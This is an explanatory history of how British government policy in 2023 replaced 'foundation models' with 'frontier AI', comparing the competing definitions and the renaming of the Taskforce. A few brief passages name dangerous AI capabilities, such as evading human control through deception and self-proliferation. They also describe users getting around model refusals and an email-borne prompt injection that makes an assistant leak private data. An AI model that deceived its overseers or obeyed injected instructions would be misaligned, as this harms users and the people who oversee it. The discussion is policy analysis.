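# How British government policy adopted the term "frontier AI"

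## Foundation models in British AI policy before the change

In 2023, the British government adopted the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI models. That spring, ministers and officials still wrote about "foundation models", a much broader class, and in April they put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. By October they had defined the new term as covering "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones (quoted in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*).

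The choice of term determines which systems a policy covers, and so helps determine which companies might face duties and which risks officials study. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and uses in its search engine, is a foundation model by the standard definition. A policy on foundation models therefore has to consider BERT and the many programs that developers have built on models like it, while a policy on frontier AI can leave BERT out because far more capable models existed by 2023.

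### The basic concepts

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). It means any model trained on broad data, usually "using self-supervision at scale", that developers can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the raw data itself. BERT, for example, learned by guessing a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Because people don't have to label the data, developers can train on enormous quantities of text or images.

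The result is a general model that people then adapt to particular tasks. One way is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples from the task. Another is to describe the task in a written prompt. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. It could do a passable job on many tasks from a prompt alone, an ability that, according to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained it for or foreseen.

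The Stanford group rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it does not convey that these models are unfinished. "Foundation model" describes a model's role as an incomplete base on which other people build products, not its quality. The term is also a warning, since every product built on a foundation model can inherit its defects.

A large language model, or LLM, is a foundation model trained mainly on text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. LLMs were the best-known foundation models in 2023, but there were others, such as Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, distinguishes the model from the application in its explainer *What is a foundation model?* (2023). ChatGPT is an application that runs on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families of models. Ministers often treated models and applications as the same thing.

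Narrow AI, by contrast, does a single task or a small set of tasks. AlphaFold, from the London company Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins but cannot hold a conversation or write a program. A narrow system can still be very powerful within its field, as AlphaFold showed by solving a problem that biologists had struggled with for decades.

General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks. Google DeepMind's Gato, for example, is a single model that plays games, captions images, chats and controls a robot arm. In ordinary use, "general-purpose AI" overlaps heavily with "foundation model". The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the two terms as near-synonyms, and POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, gives foundation models as its example of general-purpose AI. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition of general-purpose AI.

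The line between foundation models and narrow ones is less clear than these examples suggest. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggested that a regulator could distinguish them by the breadth of their training data and the range of tasks they can perform. Data would count as broad if it covered many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a large web crawl would qualify but a weather dataset would not. A regulator could also list kinds of model, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many topics, and treat any model that matches the list as a foundation model. The paper presented this as a first attempt and called for a better definition.

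The last concept is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. In the EU's AI Act, for instance, lawmakers used a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, to identify especially powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when lawmakers proposed it. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but officials can count it.

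### Regulating the use and not the technology

British policy at the start of 2023 had little need for these distinctions. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government had proposed to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept this position in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal statement of policy proposals, which ministers presented to Parliament on 29 March.

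Under the plan, existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The medicines regulator, for instance, would apply the principles to medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority would apply them to financial services. The principles would have no statutory force at first. DSIT expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to them later, if that proved necessary. It ruled out creating a new regulator for AI.

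The government reasoned that risk depends on how a system is used. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk even inside critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. A regulator who knows the sector can distinguish between these uses, which a general rule for chatbots would treat alike.

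This approach also let DSIT avoid hard questions of definition. It described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and said it did not need "rigid legal definitions" because it was not creating blanket rules for particular technologies. The white paper does define a foundation model, as a type of AI model trained on a vast quantity of data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but according to a footnote, the glossary's entries are not meant as legal definitions. The wording differs from Stanford's in describing the training data as vast rather than broad. Few people probably noticed the difference, since no obligation depended on the phrase.

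General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme. Within months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, companies had used it to build a search assistant (Microsoft's Bing Chat), a language course (Duolingo Max), a school tutor (Khan Academy's Khanmigo) and an aid for blind people (Be My Eyes). If the model tended to state falsehoods with great confidence, the fault would appear in all four products. A sector regulator could deal with the product in its own field, but the fault would have arisen in training, before any of the products existed.

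No British regulator was responsible for that earlier stage as a whole. The Information Commissioner's Office could look into the personal data in a training set, but it had largely no remit to judge whether the finished model was reliable or safe to build on. DSIT wrote that LLMs were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and that this made governance challenging. Regulators could not easily extend their powers to fill the gap either. DSIT warned in a footnote to the white paper that a regulator might face a legal challenge if it tried to enforce a principle beyond its remit.

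Responsibility was just as hard to assign, because a firm that buys access to a model often cannot see how it works or fix it, and the developer cannot foresee every way customers will use it. DSIT worried that making the users of AI liable could discourage them from adopting it, and that placing too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models "would hamper innovation". It concluded that it was too soon to decide.

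DSIT also wrote that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, including LLMs, at that point. It feared that doing so would stifle innovation, prevent adoption and distort the British AI industry. Instead, it promised to make LLMs a core focus of its monitoring and to keep working on the question of responsibility.

The March 2023 white paper does contain one different proposal, though only as an example in a case study. DSIT suggested that officials could monitor the compute developers use to train LLMs, because compute is much easier to assess than data or talent. This "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". DSIT added that the measure might lose its value if development became more open-source, and it asked the public for views. Such a reporting rule would have separated the largest models from all the others,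 which the term "foundation model" does not do, and it would have applied to the technology whatever its use.

Extreme risks were equally marginal. DSIT mentioned "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity risks as high-impact but low-probability events that a central government unit should monitor. It did not connect them with foundation models in particular.

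The position drew immediate criticism, for different reasons. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute and similar groups objected to the lack of any significant mention of foundation models. The document did have a section on them, but the complaint is fair if applied to the lack of action. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, predicted "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". By contrast, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks, used its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* to welcome the recognition that foundation models might need different regulation from sector-specific applications.

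Some respondents to the government's 2022 consultation also suggested that rules aimed at foundation models, whose developers are often large companies, would help competition by relieving smaller firms of liability. DSIT reported the suggestion and left the matter with sector regulators.

### The Foundation Model Taskforce

While DSIT was postponing the regulation of foundation models, ministers were planning to acquire them. The Integrated Review Refresh, a March 2023 update of the UK's foreign and security policy, contained the first announcement. Under the heading "Generate strategic advantage", it cited ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, and promised a taskforce of experts from government and industry to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Sovereign capability means, roughly, that a country can build or run a technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

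The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers, had been pressing for something similar since December 2022. Its April briefing note, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), argued that the cost of these models had left their development to a few large companies. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5–12 million, excluding maintenance. The Council warned that unless Britain built a national capability, the country would face a technology gap that became harder to close over time.

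The Council wanted this capability to serve seven functions: scrutinise, steward, grow, promote, innovate, collaborate and secure. Its model for the first, scrutiny, was NACA, the American aeronautics committee founded in 1915, which tested aircraft that others had built. An "AI proving ground" would do the same for foundation models. The idea resembles what the Taskforce later became. But in the Council's plan, testing was one aim alongside business growth, public procurement and open research, and much of its purpose was to get working systems into use.

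On 24 April the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an initial £100 million for an expert taskforce. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is the clearest evidence of what "foundation model" meant in British policy then. The money was to ensure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". It would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which had been responsible for securing vaccines for the country quickly.

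Ministers cited research, which they did not name, suggesting that wide adoption of the technology could triple national productivity growth. They also said it might raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade, help doctors diagnose illness faster and reduce the time teachers spend on paperwork. A further £900 million or so, already promised for a supercomputer and other computing facilities, would pay for the processing power.

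Safety was prominent in the announcement, but ministers treated it mainly as a way to make hospitals and firms willing to use the models. Donelan called the safety and reliability of such systems "the greatest capability we can develop" and said that the Taskforce would prioritise them, because safety would give the public and business "the trust they need to confidently adopt this technology". Elsewhere in the release, ministers also presented work on safety as a way to support trust and "drive their adoption". They did not mention biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of human control.

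Official definitions of "foundation model" varied that spring. DSIT had stressed vast data and adaptability. The AI Council was more cautious, and wrote of models that people can adapt to different tasks, "albeit of a similar nature". The April press release emphasised "broad and sophisticated capabilities across many tasks" and left adaptation out of the definition. None of these definitions compares one model with another, so a small model and the best in the world both qualify if they are broad enough.

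Foundation models were a sensible category for a government acting as a customer and sponsor. A hospital that wants help drafting letters needs a reliable model that it can adapt, and a modest one may be enough. A British start-up could contribute to national capability without overtaking OpenAI. Ministers cared how models compared with the world's leading ones because they wanted Britain to be competitive, but they did not yet use that comparison to decide which models needed special scrutiny.

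## Where the term "frontier AI" came from

When ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, at least one leading AI company was already writing about "frontier" models. Between May and July, researchers and companies published three definitions of the word. All three concern highly capable models that can do many kinds of task, but they differ on whether a frontier model must be dangerous and how it must compare with existing models.

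### Uses before May 2023

Nobody has identified a single inventor of the term. People have used "frontier" as an ordinary adjective for new technology for decades. *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traces the phrase and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary cites a 1955 American magazine that placed guided missiles at the frontier of technology.

The blogger searched the news database Nexis and found the first uses of "frontier AI" as a set phrase in about 2018. Quite a few came from Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised work on "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, CIO Magazine credited China with leading the way on frontier AI research such as deep learning. Scopus, a database of research articles, had only nine uses of the phrase, the earliest in a 2019 article on medicine by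 Chinese authors. Another Chinese article from 2019 counted expert systems among frontier AI technologies, although programmers had been building those long before the deep learning boom.

Investors used the phrase too. In April 2018, *Frontier AI* (Turck, 2018) surveyed progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Turck never defined the term "frontier AI". One of the main examples was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi. The later policy definitions would have excluded AlphaZero because it could only play those games.

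In all these cases "frontier" meant roughly "cutting-edge". None of the writers used it to separate one class of models from another, or to identify models that a government should watch. Even people who worked on AI policy sometimes used other terms. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) referred to "state of the art" and "cutting-edge" systems. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the best-known paper on frontier AI 16 months later.

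The AI company Anthropic used the term in a sense closer to the later one in *Core views on AI safety*, a long statement of its strategy published on 8 March 2023. The company wrote that safety research on "frontier" AI systems was necessary. It put the word in quotation marks there but used "frontier models" without them in the heading above. Anthropic did not define the term, but it clearly meant the largest and most capable models. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Researchers who worked with models "far behind the frontier" might therefore miss what mattered. This was an argument for a safety-minded company to build such models, and Anthropic did not yet present them as a category for regulators.

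The blogger at Making Science Public had started from a dispute about who coined the term. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for the source. The first proper definition he could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), but he understood that people had used the term earlier. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) credits that paper with introducing the term "frontier model".

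The dates rule out both attributions, at least in their simple form. Anthropic had used "frontier models" in a heading four months before the July paper, and the general phrase was at least five years old. Stilgoe's broader complaint is better supported, since staff of the leading AI companies helped write all three definitions that followed.

### May 2023: close to the best models, and different from them

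*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was the earliest of the three. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and policy researchers. They wanted developers to test whether a model had dangerous capabilities, such as skill in hacking or weapons design, and whether it tended to use them harmfully. They used "extreme risks" to mean events on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political and social disruption.

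They expected such risks to be concentrated, in the near term, at the frontier of research and development. They "loosely" defined the frontier by two conditions, and a model had to meet both:

- It is "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models".
- It differs from other models in its scale, its design, or the resulting mix of capabilities and behaviours.

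The first condition is included because a more capable model can do more kinds of task, and so offers more ways to cause harm. This matters especially for extreme harm, which is so hard to cause that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail, as Shevlane and colleagues noted. The second is included because researchers understand new kinds of model less well.

If a second company had built a near copy of GPT-4, with the same size, design and behaviour, it would have met the first condition but not the second, novelty, because researchers would already have known roughly what to expect from it. A slightly weaker model with an unfamiliar architecture could have qualified. The Frontier Model Forum and the British government later left out novelty as a separate condition.

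Under this definition, a model can be at the frontier without having any of the nine dangerous capabilities the paper lists, which include deception, political strategy and the ability to spread copies of itself. The paper recommends that developers test frontier models first to find out whether they are dangerous. It also acknowledges that measuring "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weigh them. This was tolerable because the paper gave advice and imposed no duties.

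### July 2023: dangerous enough to need special rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared on OpenAI's website on 6 July 2023. It has 24 authors, seven of whom had also worked on the May paper. Its six main contributors are listed alphabetically, starting with Markus Anderljung, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Three of the six came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Eight of the 24 authors gave an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company. The rest came from universities, think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and CLTR, and the law firm Akin Gump. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorsed every claim.

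Under the authors' definition, a frontier AI model is a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples of such capabilities are:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with little instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic power
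- evading human control through deception

Four days later, Anderljung and two co-authors published a summary on GovAI's website with slightly different wording, in which the capabilities would "severely threaten public safety and global security". British officials adopted that version in September.

"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, rather than those that do, because many of the precautions it proposed have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. By the time a developer has proof of danger, it has already trained the model and may have released it. The paper also said that no foundation model in use in 2023 appeared to have capabilities as dangerous as those it listed, so a definition limited to models that do have them would have covered none of them.

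Because the definition includes the word "could", somebody has to decide which models might be dangerous. The authors thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could be. They suggested identifying these models at first by their very large amounts of training compute. They cited an estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had yet used and ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. So although the definition was meant to capture danger, in practice the authors relied on a comparison with existing models. They said their wording was too imprecise for regulation and discussed more exact alternatives in an appendix.

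Two other choices shaped the category. The first was to leave out narrow models, even dangerous ones. The authors knew that such models exist. Researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But whoever builds a system for that purpose intends the harm, or at least foresees it. The authors thought that existing laws should already cover such cases, that lawmakers should urgently amend them where they do not, and that courts would find it easier to hold the developer liable. Foundation models were different because a dangerous capability could appear without anyone having sought it. A foundation model that somebody could fine-tune into a threat in one narrow field would still count as frontier AI.

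The second choice was to avoid the term "general-purpose AI", because European lawmakers were already using it in the draft AI Act and the authors did not want readers to confuse the two. They described frontier AI as a related but narrower class, with abilities that are "relatively advanced and novel". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that "frontier AI" compares a model with existing capabilities, while "general-purpose AI" stresses the range of what it can do. British officials did not share the worry about confusion, and used the phrase "general-purpose AI models" in their own definition in *Frontier AI*, the UK government's October report on capabilities and risks.

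### Why frontier models would need their own rules

The case for special rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* rests on three problems that, the authors argue, set these models apart from other software.

The authors call the first the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Researchers had seen this with arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. The authors acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or come from the way people measure them. Nobody can test for every task a foundation model might be good at. Abilities can also grow after release, when customers fine-tune a model or connect it to tools such as a search engine. Users had found, for example, that telling a language model to reason step by step improved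 its answers.

The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably make a model behave as they intend. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send out its owner's private data when it reads the message. Often the same ability is useful or harmful depending on who uses it. A company drafting internal messages and a propagandist writing disinformation both want fluent text, and the developer cannot tell them apart in advance.

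The "proliferation problem" is that models spread. Training the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished model is vastly cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than build one. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model it shared only with researchers who applied for access. Within a week, people had posted the trained model on several public websites. Rivals can also catch up through ordinary research. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind appears to have had Gopher, which did better on many tests.

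These problems make one another worse. A developer might publish a model without knowing that it can help people build weapons, and by the time somebody discovers this, criminals or hostile governments may have copies. The argument also differs here from the approach in DSIT's white paper. Sector regulators can supervise hospitals and banks, which are easy to identify, but they have much less control over a criminal who downloads a model. "Frontier AI Regulation" did not reject sector rules, but argued that they would leave some of the most severe risks uncovered and that regulation should also apply during development and after release.

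They proposed three building blocks for it:

- **Safety standards.** Governments, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop these together, and lawmakers could later make them compulsory.
- **Visibility for regulators.** Developers would have to disclose information about their models, and auditors and protected whistleblowers would supply more.
- **Compliance.** Options range from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority with the power to fine companies, and to licences for releasing or even developing a model.

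The first set of standards would have developers assess the risks of each model, let outside experts test it, base the conditions of release on the results, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A model at the lowest level of risk, such as a chatbot that can answer school-level biology questions, would need no special restrictions. The developer of a model at the highest level, such as an assistant that could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture without help, should not release it and should consider deleting it.

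Licensing was the most contentious idea in "Frontier AI Regulation". The paper compared a licence for release with the approval of new medicines, and a licence for development with the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States. It reserved licensing for activities where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate. It warned that licensing could overburden the developers of existing systems, slow useful innovation, concentrate power in the few companies with licences, or let those companies influence the regulators who depended on their expertise. The last risk was awkward because so many of the paper's authors came from industry, and the paper's remedy was to seek advice from academics and civil society before acting.

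The authors did not all agree on the definition. Some preferred a relative one, which would define frontier development as any attempt to produce "novel and broad AI capabilities". A regulator might apply it by counting models that use more training compute than any system already in use. This appealed to them because nobody would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules applied to it. The majority kept danger in the definition because doing so tied regulation to its purpose, public safety. The authors list the question among their main uncertainties and ask readers for their views.

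### 26 July 2023: better than anything that exists

Three weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models relative to existing ones. Google's blog version of the joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defines a frontier model as a large machine-learning model that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

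This definition does not mention danger, although the founders gave safety as the Forum's purpose. They promised to share research, build a public library of tests and exchange information about risks with governments. They also used the definition to decide who could join. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", show a strong commitment to safety, and contribute to the joint work. A company that made only smaller or older models did not qualify, however dangerous or widely used those models were.

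Read literally, the definition excludes every existing model, because even the best one cannot exceed a group that includes itself. A new model could meet the definition on release, but would then become the standard for the next one. The founders would therefore have had trouble showing that they had "deployed" a frontier model. They presumably meant the leading models of the day and their successors. The British government avoided the problem in October by writing "match or exceed".

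Other organisations were using "frontier" in similar ways that month. Anthropic published a post on "frontier threats", which it later cited in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. In a policy submission of 20 July, CNAS (2023) defined frontier models as general-purpose foundation models "at the frontier of research and development". It gave much the same reasons for special rules as Anderljung's group: unpredictable capabilities, unreliable safety and rapid spread. However, it did not make danger part of the definition.

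### Danger or comparison

A danger-based definition and a relative one differ most on leading models that turn out to be harmless and on dangerous models that newer models have overtaken.

| Definition | What it requires | A leading but harmless model | A dangerous model that has fallen well behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Close to or above the average of the best models, and different from others | In, if it is different | Out |
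| *Frontier AI Regulation* | A highly capable foundation model that could have severely dangerous capabilities | Out, once there is good reason to think it harmless | In |
| Frontier Model Forum | More capable than the best existing models | In, while it is ahead | Out |

The more serious problem with relative definitions is that a model can stop counting as frontier when a rival releases a better one, even though it is no safer than before. It may even become more of a threat, since older models tend to be cheaper and easier to obtain. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, warns that a law with a relative definition could leave harmful models unregulated once they had fallen behind the leaders. Regulators would also have to keep updating their idea of the frontier. The review credits relative definitions with counteracting people's tendency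 to get used to rapid progress, because they compare models with the best current ones.

Danger-based definitions avoid these problems because the standard stays fixed. But they require somebody to recognise the danger, ideally before the model exists, and the tests for this were immature in 2023. LawAI also describes definitions based on compute alone, such as one that covered models within a factor of ten of GPT-4. These are easier to apply, but compute does not correspond reliably to the capabilities people worry about.

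A relative definition was probably good enough, and much easier to explain, for a government that wanted to study whatever the leading companies were about to release. A legislature that wanted to prevent particular harms had more reason to prefer the danger-based one. The two approaches have not been reconciled since. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still separates relative definitions from those that add severe risk, and concludes that the term has no agreed meaning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with a boundary that moves as technology does. It also includes leading models in specialised fields, which all three of the 2023 definitions left out.

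### What policy advocates thought the word conveyed

People who wanted governments to act on extreme risks chose their vocabulary partly for its effect on an audience. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* compares six terms and advises readers to pick one that describes the right systems without putting off their audience. It was posted in August 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many of these advocates write. The post is one person's view, with comments from three colleagues, so it is only limited evidence of what advocates in general believed, but it is useful because it was written for insiders and is frank about tactics.

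The author thought "frontier AI" was very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, which were the focus of much of AI policy work at the time. GPT-4 would qualify in 2023 but presumably would no longer qualify if OpenAI released a much more powerful successor. Two of the colleagues used the term in the same way, for systems more advanced than almost all others of their time. One of them used a separate term, "high-risk systems", for dangerous models, and was wary of any language that implied a single threshold at which AI becomes catastrophic.

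*Frontier AI Regulation* did not use the term in this everyday sense, and the post's author noticed the mismatch. A future model that was powerful by the standards of 2023 could meet the paper's danger-based definition without being among the best of its own day, but few people would naturally call it a frontier model.

The word had mostly favourable connotations. It suggested discovery and innovation, and it had a good record in Washington, where John F. Kennedy had campaigned on a "New Frontier" and legislators had more recently proposed an Endless Frontier Act to fund science. One person, however, associated it with American expansion and colonialism. The author also noted that the industry seemed to have settled on the term, as in the name of the Frontier Model Forum. Anyone who used it might therefore appear more sympathetic to AI companies than they were.

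The alternatives had drawbacks too. "Advanced AI" was plain and neutral, but speakers would have to explain how advanced a system had to be. "General-purpose AI" sounded less speculative than "artificial general intelligence" and had weaker links to the developers, but it did not single out the leading models. "Superintelligence" sounded to many people like science fiction. "Highly capable foundation model" might mean much the same as "frontier model" to officials who already knew the term "foundation model" from the debate over the EU's AI Act. Microsoft had used versions of the full phrase in a policy paper that May.

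The author's main reservation was that the term leaves out models behind the frontier. These could also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a larger and more varied group of people would have access to them. The post therefore recommends the term for work on the leading models, but warns that AI governance should also cover the models behind them.

Governments were already adopting the term "frontier AI". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* includes among its examples the White House document on the voluntary commitments AI companies made in July 2023, several weeks before British ministers renamed their Taskforce. A reader commented on the post that the British government was also using the term in its goals for the AI Safety Summit.

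## How "frontier AI" replaced "foundation models" in official documents

British officials changed the purpose of the Taskforce before they changed its name. In April 2023, ministers announced it mainly as a way to buy and build foundation models for the country. By mid-June they were presenting it as a safety research team, but they still described its subject as "foundation models". The term "frontier AI" entered official use through preparations for the AI Safety Summit. Officials added it to the Taskforce's name on 7 September, and by the end of that month they had given the term a different definition.

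### Safety research under the old name

On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), calls AI "the next technological frontier", using "frontier" in its ordinary sense.

In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), given on 12 June, Sunak used "frontier" more narrowly, to describe a few developers rather than a class of models. He called the same three companies "the frontier labs" and announced that they would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

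Six days later, ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. The government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, makes safety research a key focus for the months before the summit and repeats the companies' promise of access. But officials dropped the word "frontier" and wrote throughout about foundation models, which they defined as general-purpose systems "trained on massive data sets" that people can apply across the economy.

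The measures Hogarth agreed to for his conflicts of interest also referred to "foundation models". They included selling his holdings in companies that built these models or safety tools for them. A rule covering only frontier models might have let him keep shares in companies that developed weaker ones.

The turn to safety cannot by itself explain the adoption of "frontier AI", because officials had already described a safety programme in terms of "foundation models". For a while they used the two terms for different projects. In a written answer from that period, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a minister said that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", while the Taskforce would ensure "UK leadership in foundation models", such as those behind ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion.

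On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, three of which used the phrase "frontier AI". Those three called for a shared understanding of its risks, a process for international collaboration on its safety, and measures that individual organisations should take. The government also referred to the companies it planned to consult as "frontier AI organisations". It did not define "frontier AI" or mention foundation models. The closest it came to a definition was "the most powerful AI systems", particularly those with potentially dangerous capabilities, which described the systems both by their power relative to others and by the danger they might pose.

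### The renaming on 7 September

Hogarth announced the new name three days later, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He wrote that an AI system that approached human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and one that became better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop tests for these risks, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". He said the Taskforce was changing its name that day because of these "potentially significant frontier risks".

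This explains why Hogarth wanted the name to reflect the Taskforce's work on risk, but not why he preferred "frontier AI" to, say, "advanced AI". He did not define the new term or compare it with the old one, and the body of the report does not mention the Taskforce's previous name.

Several organisations reposted or adapted the accompanying government press release, including North East Technology Park, a science park in County Durham, which published its version as *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK’s Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). According to the release, the group would focus on frontier AI, particularly systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security".

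*Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*, an article on the technology news site UKTN, gives a full definition of frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models whose possible dangerous capabilities are "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". UKTN quotes the definition without naming its source, and the reposted versions of the release do not include it, so the article is the best evidence for the exact words. The release does support the definition, since it also pairs "public safety" with "global security".

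The government's definition matches the one in GovAI's July summary of *Frontier AI Regulation* word for word. The definition in the full paper is slightly different, so whoever wrote the government's version almost certainly took it from the summary.

The definition was based on danger. It also made frontier models a kind of foundation model, so officials had narrowed the Taskforce's subject without giving up the older concept.

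The change was incomplete even within the release. In BusinessCloud's published version, the Taskforce has £100 million to lead "the safe and reliable development of frontier AI models", but Hogarth says he is working on "the safe and reliable development of foundation models". Ministers had used "safe and reliable foundation models" in April. It looks as if a press officer put the new term into an old sentence and left the chairman's quotation unchanged.

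Readers could take several meanings from the announcement. In the Independent, McGrath's *Turing Prize laureate and GCHQ boss join Sunak’s AI taskforce* (2023) referred to "so-called" frontier AI models, presumably because the phrase was unfamiliar. The industry association techUK told its members in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the renamed body was looking at the risks of "the most advanced AI models". This defines frontier AI relative to other models, whereas the definition UKTN quoted was based on danger. BusinessCloud gave ChatGPT as an example of frontier AI, where other versions of the release refer vaguely to "cutting-edge" large-scale models.

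### Hogarth's evidence to the House of Lords

Five days after the renaming, Hogarth appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee at the first hearing of its inquiry into large language models. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that the peers were using "large language models" as a third term, which the chair said were "also sometimes known as foundation models". Baroness Harding remarked that her briefing from the previous week had called Hogarth's team the Foundation Model Taskforce, and that it now had another name. She asked what its objectives were.

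Hogarth answered the question about objectives but did not discuss the name. "The core objective is state capacity," he said, meaning the government needed experts of its own. When Britain decided how to regulate IVF and embryo research, it could draw on extensive expertise in universities and the public sector. In AI, leading academics had moved to companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to get money, computing power and data. The frontier was now "very much defined by private companies", and the state could not check what they said about the safety of their own systems. He had found one researcher with a background in machine learning when he arrived at DSIT, and eleven weeks later he had ten people with frontier expertise.

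In this account, the frontier is where a few companies are doing the most advanced work, which is close to what Sunak had meant by "frontier labs". But Hogarth justified the urgency by the danger, citing briefings about potentially serious increases in some national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks. He also used the new definition loosely. His examples of companies assessing their own work were GPT-4 and AlphaFold, and AlphaFold is a narrow system, not a foundation model.

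Harding then asked whether the Taskforce was now developing ways to reduce risk instead of creating opportunities for the UK. "No, not at all," Hogarth replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said he had put national security first because delay could do great harm, and that he would build capacity in other areas at the same time. The press release had included a similar promise that the Taskforce would build up its work on public sector uses of AI and on British capability in the coming months.

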